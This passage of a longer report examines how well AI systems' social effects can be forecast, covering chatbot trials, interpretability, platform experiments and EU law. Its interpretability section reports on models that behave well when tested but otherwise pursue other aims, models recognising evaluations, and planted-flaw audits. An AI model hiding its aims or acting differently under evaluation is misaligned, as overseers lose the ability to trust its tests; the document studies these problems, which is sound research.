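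Professional scientists report large benefits from AI, but the rest of their work limits these benefits too. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, but they also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

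A laboratory that produces ten hypotheses a week and can test eight adds two to its backlog each week. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, the backlog grows by twelve a week and the laboratory still tests eight. It may make more discoveries if AI also helps it pick the best eight, but extra hypotheses alone won't lead to more discoveries. Someone forecasting the effect on science therefore needs to know how fast the laboratory can run experiments, which depends on its equipment and staff and could differ considerably from one laboratory to another.

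These are scientists' own estimates, and the survey had no comparison group, so the seven-hour figure could be too high or too low. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI currently helps less in the laboratory than elsewhere. If robots and better models change that, testing could stop being the slow step, and the bottleneck would move again. In an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says discovery is still constrained by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at". A forecast based on today's bottleneck would need revising when those tasks change.

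### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

A month before the flattering update, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial of how extended chatbot use affects people's emotional lives. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

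The researchers had written the instructions for both voices themselves. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people with the engaging voice ended up slightly less dependent on the chatbot, and slightly less lonely, than people who typed. Many people would expect the most human-sounding version to create the most emotional dependence. People also shared more about themselves in text. The researchers suggest that without a voice, users can imagine whichever one they find most comfortable.

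The differences were very small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed. Adjusting for time also makes the comparison less reliable, because the voices affected how long people used the chatbot. People who typed averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2. Comparing only people who spent equal time removes part of the voice's effect, and the groups being compared may contain different kinds of people.

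People who discussed personal matters finished the trial slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Whether personal conversations are good for people therefore depends on which outcome one cares about, and knowing how the chatbot was designed would not settle that.

The trial's most quoted finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, so heavy use could have made them lonelier, or people whose month was going badly could have turned to the chatbot more. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but no group went without a chatbot for comparison, so the season could explain both changes. OpenAI took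 part in the research and had full access to GPT-4o's weights, but it could not have used them to work out whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

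## What can knowledge of the internals guarantee about a deployed system?

Some facts with large social consequences are easier to find inside a model than anywhere else, and the case for interpretability rests on them.

### The case for looking inside

A model might learn to behave well when people are checking it and pursue some other aim when they are not. A survey of its users could not reveal this before it affected them, and ordinary tests would miss it if the model could recognise a test. This is a central worry of *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He compares looking for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists.

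Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably find a tendency to lie or seek power, or a hole in the safeguards, before a company relied on the model. The scan could also show what dangerous knowledge the model has and put limits on the range of errors the model can make, which would help in settings such as finance, where a few mistakes may do great damage. Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

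Anthropic has tested this in an exercise. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. The exercise is informative because the red team knew the right answer, but it was easier than a real search because the blue teams knew there was a flaw to find.

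Examining the model's internals also helped Anthropic audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model might have been well behaved in general, or it might have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Repeating the tests could not have shown which explanation was right, so a team led by Jack Lindsey altered the model's activations to make it less aware of being tested.

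Interpretability may also explain failures and suggest repairs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) argues that some faults, such as bias and made-up facts, persist or get worse as models grow. Ordinary tests detect these faults but don't explain their causes. If researchers could find the parts of the model responsible, developers might fix them without retraining the whole model, which is expensive and can introduce new faults. Orgad and colleagues admit that such repairs are not yet fully practical.

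All of this concerns the model rather than society, but it would matter to any social forecast. A forecaster who wrongly believes a model is honest will mispredict its effects, no matter how well she understands its users.

### What the tools can do now

Complete knowledge of a leading model is still far off. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

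The leading teams have also changed their aims. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how networks produce their behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that the company needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents. Nanda and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025.

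Interpretability tools keep improving. Earlier tools produced outputs so complex that they needed interpreting too, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning activations into ordinary text. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a better way to identify the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, though they call the result preliminary.

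A harder problem is knowing when to trust the tools' results. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) collects similar results from AI. Several popular methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, even though these networks have learned nothing to explain.

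Méloux and colleagues replaced the weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using only the network's activations, and the classifier did better than chance. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a classifier can find patterns in them. Researchers who got this result from the trained model might have concluded that it had learned to recognise sentiment.

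Méloux and colleagues trace the problem to identifiability, which also kept the school from learning how its predictions affected its pupils. Several incompatible explanations can fit everything researchers have recorded about a network. Even interventions can mislead, because large networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If researchers switch off a part that matters, another may take over, and they could wrongly conclude that the first part did nothing. Comparing each finding with the same analysis of a randomised network removes some false discoveries, but Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar.

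Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability is the wrong approach because networks are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracing molecules. Since a model's weights can fill terabytes, they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough to understand without losing the rare cases where the danger often lies. They say a decade of work has produced almost nothing, and would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, as the persona-vector method does for traits such as sycophancy.

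Their verdict on the results now looks too harsh, since Anthropic uses these methods in audits and investigations. But their doubts about complete explanations gain support from the two teams' change of aims. The compression argument is weaker than it looks, because a fact about an enormous system can still be short. If the last line of a million-line program replaces any price above $100 with $100, anyone can tell from that line alone that the program will never charge more than $100.

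### Five kinds of guarantee

A very simple model is a good example of what someone could guarantee after studying a model, because we can understand it completely. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used one that estimates the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, such as $350,000 for the number of bathrooms, and adds up the results.

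| What the guarantee covers | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A component | The model adds $350,000 per bathroom | Reading that part of the model |
| Behaviour on tested inputs | The model's estimates for these 12 apartments | Running the model on them |
| Behaviour on all inputs | One more bathroom always raises the estimate by $350,000 | A proof that covers every possible apartment |
| Effects, given a stated social response | If buyers move halfway towards the estimate, one that is $200,000 above a buyer's own raises hers by $100,000 | The estimates and an assumption about buyers |
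| Effects without qualification | Publishing the model will raise local prices by 3% | The true response of buyers, sellers and competing valuation tools, now and later |

Reading one number in the apartment model gives a guarantee about all inputs, but in a large network, a fact about one component may guarantee very little about behaviour. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internals and how well the model's answers dealt with it. The model had the relevant information but often failed to use it.

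Tests can show what a model does even if nobody understands how it works. They can also support a statistical guarantee about inputs that nobody tested, if the tests are a random sample of real use. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no dangerous answer, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations would contain one. But a system that handles 100 million conversations a week could still give dangerous answers in nearly 100,000 of them.

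Even this limit holds only while people use the model in the same way and it behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. Use of ChatGPT changed when more people began asking it for personal advice. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. Konrad and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from each, would tell which was which about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains how the company uses fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and where each falls short.

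A guarantee about all inputs is much harder to get for a language model. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so testing can't cover them all and the guarantee would require a proof. Formal checks can provide one, but Konrad and colleagues point out that these checks are decisive only within the formal system someone has specified. A checker could prove that a program never outputs a number above 100. To prove that a chatbot never misleads anyone, someone would first have to define misleading in formal terms, and the definition would have to refer to what readers already believe.

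To say anything about a deployed system's effects, an analyst has to combine what she knows about the model with a description of how people respond to it. She can prove that the effects follow from the two together, but if the description is wrong, the forecast may fail even though the proof is valid.

### Watching people use a transparent model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built the apartment model to test the common assumption that people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same estimates. Some people also saw the numbers by which the model multiplied each feature, while for others the model was a black box. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

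In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's price estimate for each apartment, saw the actual estimate, and then estimated the price themselves. Most of the apartments were typical. The last was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate for it was far too high because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

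People who could see inside the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But on typical apartments they followed its estimates no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, though following them more closely would have made them more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see inside the model corrected its mistake less than people who could not, even though they could see the number that caused it.

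A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave much the same results. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the unusual apartment, so in the fourth experiment they told some participants when an apartment was unusual. For these participants, the difference between the transparent model and the black box almost disappeared.

The model's estimates were identical in every group, but people's decisions differed because of what else was on the screen. A guarantee about a model's outputs is therefore not directly a guarantee about people's decisions. A company that published its model's workings to help users catch errors might have made them catch fewer. The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so the result doesn't show that trained auditors would do worse with access to the internals, and Anthropic's blue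 teams suggest that experts can benefit.

### One model, two societies

There is a general reason why a model's internals can't guarantee its effects. Let F(M, S) be the effect of deploying model M in society S. In the earlier school example, the same model widened the gap between two groups of pupils by ten points in one society and narrowed it by ten points in another:

F(M, S₁) = +10 and F(M, S₂) = −10.

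An analyst who studies only the model has to give one answer, g(M), for both societies. If she answers +10, she is right about S₁ and wrong about S₂ by 20 points. If she answers 0, she is wrong by 10 points in both. No answer brings her larger error below 10 points, which is half the difference between the two effects. This is true of any function g, even one that uses a perfect account of every computation in the network, because M is the same in both societies.

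This is almost trivial as logic, but it matters because real societies often differ in ways that change the effect. In the traffic simulations, full adoption of Google Maps lowered emissions in Milan and slightly raised them in Rome. The same place at different times can also count as two societies, if people have come to trust a system more or have forgotten how they managed without it.

A trained model contains traces of the society that produced its data, and these are sometimes useful. A model trained mostly on Italian traffic will probably run in Italy, and its weights may reveal a lot about Italian roads. But the traces may not include the facts needed to predict the model's effects. In the example of the school that predicted final marks from past ones, records from before the change of model fitted any strength of feedback equally well, so training on them would have produced the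 same network whether teachers ignored the predictions or relied on them.

A capable language model might also have learned enough about people to forecast its own effects, but it would need information about where the company was deploying it. Without that information, it would have to give the same forecast for both societies, whether we prompted it for the forecast or tried to read it from its activations. If someone described the society to it, the description would be the missing evidence, and the forecast could be no better than that description.

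This kind of evidence exists for a real algorithm that, like the one in the earlier example, relied on patients' past healthcare costs. Many American hospitals used it to decide which patients should get extra help. A study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. Smart and Kasirzadeh report that Black patients' care cost on average $1,800 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

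Suppose a hospital offers extra help to anyone whose care cost more than $9,000 last year, and two patients are equally ill. In a society with equal access to care, each received $10,000 of care, so both get help. With unequal access, one received $10,000 and the other $8,200, so only the first gets help. The rule is transparent, but nobody could tell from the rule alone whether it would treat equally ill patients equally.

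Smart and Kasirzadeh call for socio-structural explanations, which explain a model's output partly by the institutions, norms and inequalities around it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She got it because her final was the best and the teacher was giving only one A. Saying that her final was original and thoughtful is not enough to explain the grade, because other students' finals might have been too. Similarly, if a hospital has a fixed number of places, a patient's chance of getting help depends on other patients' costs, which an explanation of her own score would not include.

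Socio-structural explanations also suggest different remedies. An engineer who knows why the costs differ can train the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost. But Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that these explanations require sociological expertise, which many engineers lack, and that they are not useful in every case. They are also easier to find after the harm than before it, because a society has many inequalities and a forecaster has to work out which of them a new model's decisions will reflect.

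### Bounds, exclusions and directions

The two-societies argument rules out forecasting an effect from the model alone only if that effect differs among the possible societies. Knowledge of the model becomes much more useful if a forecaster can narrow down those societies, or if some fact holds in all of them.

One thing she may be able to prove is an upper limit on the effect. The performative prediction literature measures how strongly a society's data respond to a change of model by a number ε. If someone has established an upper limit on ε, then replacing model θ with model φ can change the average of any recorded outcome by at most

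ε × (distance between θ and φ).

This follows from the definition of the earth mover's distance, because shifting an average by some amount requires moving the data at least that far. Suppose a lender changes one parameter of its credit model by 0.05, and economists have shown that ε is at most 0.4. The share of borrowers who default can then change by at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, or two percentage points.

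| Upper limit on ε | Largest possible change in the default rate |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 points |
| 0.4 | 2 points |
| 4 | 20 points |

The lender can calculate the exact distance between the models by inspecting them, but the table shows that this helps little unless someone has also studied the borrowers. With an ε of up to 4, the limit is too loose to be reassuring. It also doesn't show whether defaults would rise or fall, and it covers only outcomes that the lender records.

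An analyst can also rule out harms that require an output the model can't give. The program that sold $4.1 billion of contracts during the flash crash of 2010 had no price limit. If its code had included a rule never to sell below 1,100 points, anyone could have proved that it would not sell for less, whatever happened in the market. The proof would not require a theory of how other traders behave.

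But the market price could still have fallen below 1,100, because other firms' programs could have sold for less. Showing that one system can't cause an outcome often doesn't rule out that outcome for a whole society. If a language model can't explain how to make some poison, nobody will learn it from that model, but someone might still learn it from another model, or get harmless-looking parts of the answer from several. To rule out the harm, an analyst has to know what other systems are available, and that can change soon after she finishes her analysis.

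It is also hard to establish that a large model can't do something. Amodei notes that the only way to learn that a model's safeguards can be defeated is to find a trick that works, so a failed search proves little. He hopes that looking inside models will eventually let developers block all such tricks systematically. Ruling out what a model can do would then be far more useful than it is now.

Someone who knows a model's objective can also predict the direction of an effect without knowing its size. In the hospital case, the algorithm favours people with high costs. Suppose that among equally ill patients, White patients' costs are spread evenly between $5,000 and $15,000, and Black patients' costs are $1,800 lower, spread evenly between $3,200 and $13,200.

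| Cost needed to get help | White patients who get help | Equally ill Black patients who get help |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 60% | 42% |
| $12,000 | 30% | 12% |
| $14,000 | 10% | 0% |

The spread of costs is invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on it. As long as one group's costs are lower at every level of illness, no threshold will give that group more help than equally ill people in the other. The forecaster needs to know what the algorithm rewards and which group receives less care, and she can learn only the first from the algorithm's objective. If the other group received less care, the effect would be reversed. She doesn't need to know the exact size of the inequality, which is much harder to learn than its direction.

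The forecast also covers only who gets help, not whether the extra help makes patients healthier. That depends on what the hospital does for them and requires separate evidence, as it did for the pupils in Wisconsin.

### Is there any shortcut through the world?

An idea from ecology offers another reason that a forecast might fail, even if the forecaster knew everything about both the model and the society. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. Some ecologists think there is no such shortcut for ecosystems, because so much depends on chance events and on how species affect one another. They call such a system computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn its future state is to let it run.

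Critics of interpretability argue that an advanced AI system and the world it acts in will plausibly form an irreducible system. If so, the quickest way to find out what the AI will do in some environment is to run it there, and studying its circuits can't replace this. Simpler models, such as those of game theory, might still make reliable but rough predictions about a few things. As a warning, the critics cite the Human Brain Project, which they say wasted $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain from its smallest parts.

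Defenders of interpretability accept part of this. Nobody can predict every move of AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself by playing, without running it. But someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win, which is often all that matters. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model contains a computation that checks whether it is being tested, and that the model behaves very differently when they change the result of that check. They would then know something important about the model without having predicted its exact words.

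They also object to the word "irreducible" because it turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Approximate models let chemists predict a great deal and ecologists much less. We predict other people fairly well from their goals and habits without knowing anything about their neurons. Networks are also much easier to study than brains, since researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, so one failed brain project is weak evidence about networks.

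The reply seems right about models. It also fits the unstable learners described earlier, whose average behaviour was easy to predict even when the details were chaotic. The critics have given a reason to expect detailed forecasts to fail, but they have not proved that any particular rough forecast must fail.

Rough forecasts about society are harder to get from a model's internals than the chess example suggests. AlphaZero beats almost anyone, so a forecaster who knows how it works can predict that it will win without knowing its opponent. Whether a chess program will lead more people to take up the game or give it up is also a rough question, but the answer depends on the players.

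## What makes social effects more predictable?

Researchers could test whether a chess program leads more people to take up the game by giving it to randomly chosen schools and comparing the number of players there and at other schools a year later. The result would support a forecast for similar schools, even if nobody had examined how the program works. Several other methods also measure the social response directly, and they differ in what they can forecast.

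### How far a platform can move its users

A regulator may only need to know how much a company could change people's behaviour if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this:

P = the largest value, over all actions f in F, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

F is the set of changes the company could make, such as new rankings. z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do after change f, and "dist" measures how different the two are. Suppose a video site has three users and could adopt either of two new rankings. Ranking A would change their daily minutes of news by 0, +10 and −2, which is an average change of 4 minutes when increases and decreases are both counted as positive. Ranking B would add 3 minutes for everyone. The site's performative power over news viewing is the larger of the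 two averages, 4 minutes. This number doesn't show whether people would watch more or less news, or whether the change would be good for them. Hardt and colleagues stress that power and harm differ.

An investigator can estimate performative power without knowing the company's algorithm or even its objective. Testing any one change gives a lower limit, since the largest effect can't be smaller than the effect of that change. An upper limit is harder to get because it has to cover every change the company could make. It would be valuable, though, because if performative power is small, the company can gain little by steering people, and a model fitted to current data will do almost as well as the best possible one.

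Performative power also depends on the market. In a simple model with two competing firms whose services are perfect substitutes, each firm's power falls to zero because users can leave. A regulator who studied only one firm's algorithm would not learn this.

Hardt and colleagues base their measurement on an earlier study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, which compared adverts that had only just won the first slot on the page with adverts that had only just missed it. Adverts in the second slot averaged 23.26 clicks per thousand appearances, and moving to the first slot added 4.8, an increase of about 21%. To treat this as a limit on the search engine's power over all its users, Hardt and colleagues have to assume that the adverts one person sees don't affect what anyone else clicks.

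*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment using a browser extension that randomly reordered Google and Bing search results before the user saw them. The reordering took about 40 milliseconds. Over five months, 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

| Change to the Google results page | Fall in clicks on the result that Google had ranked first |
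|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42–44% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Moved down one place, with adverts and shopping boxes also on the page | 66% |

The last figure compares pages that had both changes with pages that had neither, and it covers only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. But the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a move of two places.

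Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search company that judged its ranking by clicks could therefore find support for several different rankings. It would need to vary the order to learn how many of a result's clicks came from its position.

The experiment was designed around a real dispute. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for moving rival shopping services down in search results and giving its own a prominent box. Suppose a rival gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive while it is in the top two results. If rearranging the page takes away about 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic. The 80% comes from data on the rival's visitors and could not be learned by studying Google's ranking code.

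These experiments predict what people will click in the next few seconds. They are less useful for predicting the effects of a permanent change, because users who kept finding poor results at the top might start to scroll further or switch search engines. The Commission's case also involved an experiment on Bing, which had to stop after a week because the rearranged results were noticeably worse.

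### Varying the system on purpose

Even an analyst who understands a model well often can't tell from past records how its predictions affected people, so a company that wants to know has to vary what people get. In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a small share of users and increases the share in steps. Each stage is also an experiment if the company picks the users at random and keeps the old version running for the rest.

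*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to check whether a model is changing its own data. Ordinary monitoring can detect that the data have changed, but not whether the model or something else, such as a recession, changed them. The proposed method divides cases into groups and gives each group a fixed prediction, regardless of what the model would predict. It then swaps the predictions at set intervals. If one kind of case becomes more common whenever it receives a certain prediction, and less common when it doesn't, the predictions are probably the cause.

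In simulations, the method detected feedback more often when each period was longer, because feedback had more time to build up. It also falsely detected feedback in up to 20% of runs that had none. A spam filter could set aside some messages for such a test, but a bank could hardly approve and reject loans by a fixed pattern.

Companies also need to record what they did. A useful record would include each prediction, the version of the model that made it, the date, what the person saw, and what staff did as a result. Wisconsin's schools had years of risk scores but no systematic record of the help pupils received. Meta's 2020 experiments are still hard to interpret because the dates of its emergency measures are missing.

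Some organisations can make only a few changes. A government, for example, can't adjust a tax every week. Gao and colleagues' method suits such cases because it estimates the uncertainty after each round of deployment, not only at the eventual equilibrium. All this costs money, and many systems barely affect what they predict. Fybish and Susnjak's matrix sorts models by how strongly their predictions affect outcomes and how serious the consequences are, which could help an organisation decide which models are worth the cost of a trial.

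### When a trial on individuals misleads

A company deciding whether to launch a new system wants to know the global treatment effect. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) defines this as the difference in outcomes between giving all users the new algorithm and giving all users the old one. A trial on individuals instead compares people who have the new system with people who don't, while both groups share the same environment.

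A hypothetical video site has 1,000 creators, and its viewers watch a total of 10,000 hours a week whatever the site does. Viewers divide this time among creators in proportion to each creator's weight in the ranking. The site tests a boost that doubles a creator's weight.

| Share of creators with the boost | Weekly hours per boosted creator | Weekly hours per other creator |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 |
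| 10% | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 10 | – |

In a trial on 10% of creators, the boost seems to double a creator's audience, but if the site then gives it to everyone, nobody's audience grows. The boosted creators had taken their extra audience hours from the others, so the trial counted the same hours twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. Adding more creators to both groups would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

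Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, write the error as

bias(ρ) = (effect measured with a share ρ on the new system) − (effect of a full launch).

For the boost, the bias is 9.1 hours when 10% of creators receive it and 6.7 hours when 50% do. A staged release could reveal the problem here, because a real gain of 9.1 hours should not shrink as more creators receive the boost. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage with an even split for this reason, but note that it doesn't remove the bias.

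A small trial can also miss a real benefit. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, describe a new format for the thumbnails in a feed. The company launched it in two phases. A trial before each phase found no significant effect, but the main measures improved after each launch. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, which few would do for a small trial. The recommender may also have learned to favour content that looked good in it. The paper gives no figures for the improvement, and a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one because other things could have changed at the same time.

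The two groups can affect each other even if no users ever meet. If the same recommender learns from both groups' clicks, users of the new version change what users of the old version see. The company could train a separate model on each group's data, but this can be too expensive on a large platform.

Effects can also build up after a trial would normally have ended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Among users randomly assigned to the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the clips stopped.

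Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It had rarely shown them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. When the campaign showed them some, they watched, and the recommender started to supply more. Later recommendations fit this explanation, though they don't rule out every other one. If it is right, an analyst who had read the recommender's estimates before the campaign would have made the same error.

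### Randomising whole groups

One remedy for this bias is to randomise groups whose members mainly affect one another. Suppose the video site's creators and viewers live in two separate regions, each with 500 creators and 5,000 hours of viewing. If the site boosts every creator in one region, creators in both regions still average 10 hours, so the trial correctly finds no effect. If viewers often watched videos from the other region, some of the bias would return.

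Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, applied this idea to Airbnb, where a price change for one home can send guests to another. They used past data to group similar listings, then ran a pricing experiment with two simultaneous parts, randomising single listings in one and whole groups in the other. Comparing the two gave a minimum estimate of the bias from randomising listings one at a time.

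Randomizing groups instead of individuals makes a trial's estimates less precise. If each group has m people and a share r of the variation in the outcome lies between groups, the effective number of participants is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 regions of 5,000 people and r = 0.01, that factor is about 51, so 100,000 participants provide about as much information as 2,000 would in a trial on individuals. A trial in a country with only a few suitable regions may be unable to detect a modest effect.

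Columbia Business School describes an alternative that randomises buyers and sellers at the same time, so a company can measure the competition on each side of the market and correct for it. In a switchback trial, a company switches the whole market between two versions, perhaps every few hours. This works for delivery prices if yesterday's prices barely affect today's orders, but it would work badly for X's feed, where people kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them.

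A platform can also divide its creators and viewers into closed markets, so that people in each see only videos made there. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this on a large short-video platform. Every market used the same algorithm, so any difference came from the isolation. With 10% of viewers in each market, cutting the share of creators available to them from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for new, unfamiliar content by 12.3% and completed stories by 19%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

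People in a small market have fewer videos to choose from, so the best match for each person tends to be worse. It might seem that a large enough platform would avoid this, since even 10% of a huge catalogue is huge. Shen and colleagues show that it depends on how rare excellent matches are. If the quality of matches has a "heavy tail", meaning that a few matches are far better than the rest, the expected loss from keeping a share p of the catalogue approaches

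L(p) = 1 − p^(1/α),

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 10 and p = 0.1, the loss is about 21% on any large platform, however many videos it has. The old and new algorithms still get a fair comparison in such a trial, but in a poorer market than the one the company will launch in. The researchers therefore suggest estimating this loss before a trial and choosing the size of the markets accordingly.

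Outsiders can run some trials without a company's help. Browser extensions can change what one person sees, but not what their friends see or how creators respond. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes trials on platforms that let outsiders replace a component such as the feed. Researchers can then study people in their normal surroundings and record their likes and replies directly. But the people who use these platforms may differ from those who use the largest ones.

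Comparing groups can't answer some questions, however large the groups are. A national election happens only once, and a country has only one labour market, so there is no second copy to use as a control.

### Simulated societies

Researchers have tried to simulate the missing copies of society. They write descriptions of many simulated people and use a language model to generate what each person would say or do. If this worked, a company could test a new feed on a thousand simulated countries before using it in a real one.

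Language models predict some human responses well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. People in such experiments typically work alone, reading a short text and answering questions right away.

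Predicting individuals is harder. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues gave a model extensive survey answers from real people to create a "twin" of each person, then compared the twins' answers with the same people's answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did.

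A simulation can get the average right and still make a wrong forecast about a group if it makes the group's members too alike. In the earlier example of a divided district, one green household's departure could lead all the others to leave, because each needed a slightly different share of green homes. If a simulation gave every household the average requirement of 25.5%, it would wrongly predict that nobody else would move.

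In a 2025 review of simulations built on language models, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that many studies checked only whether the simulated behaviour looked plausible. A better test would be to predict the outcome of a real experiment on a whole community before its results are published, because a model's training data may include the results of older experiments. Until simulations pass such tests, they are more useful for suggesting what might go wrong, and so what to measure, than for estimating how likely or how large an effect will be.

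### Where knowledge of the model helps

Someone who understands a system can design much better experiments on it. An analyst who knew that the short-video recommender learned from every response would have had a reason to keep measuring after the sleep campaign ended. If she knew that X's ranking weighted a reply ten times as heavily as a like, she would check whether authors had started writing posts to provoke replies. Without such knowledge, researchers have to choose what to measure from an enormous number of possible outcomes, and the more they test, the more false positives they will find.

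Understanding the model also helps analysts judge whether an old result applies to a new version. Companies update their systems so often that a six-month trial may describe a product that no longer exists. Suppose a trial finds that a chatbot makes people slightly lonelier, and the company then replaces the model. An analyst with access to both versions could compare their answers and activations, as OpenAI could have done before releasing its flattering update. If the two models behave almost identically, the old result is probably still a good guide, provided people still use the chatbot in the same way. If the new model flatters users much more, the company needs to run a new trial.

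This comparison can show that an old result is doubtful, but not what the new result will be. The analyst might find that answers have become 20% more flattering on some scale, but the old trial tested only one level of flattery. To estimate the effect of the new level, she would need trials that tested several levels.

### What European law requires

European Union law now includes some duties about how systems work and others about their effects on society. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, and its strictest rules apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

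| Provision | What it requires | Mechanism or effects |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Platforms explain the main parameters of their recommenders and why some matter more than others | Mechanism |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | The largest platforms assess risks to elections, health, children and fundamental rights, among others | Effects |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Independent auditors check each year whether the largest platforms meet their duties | Both |
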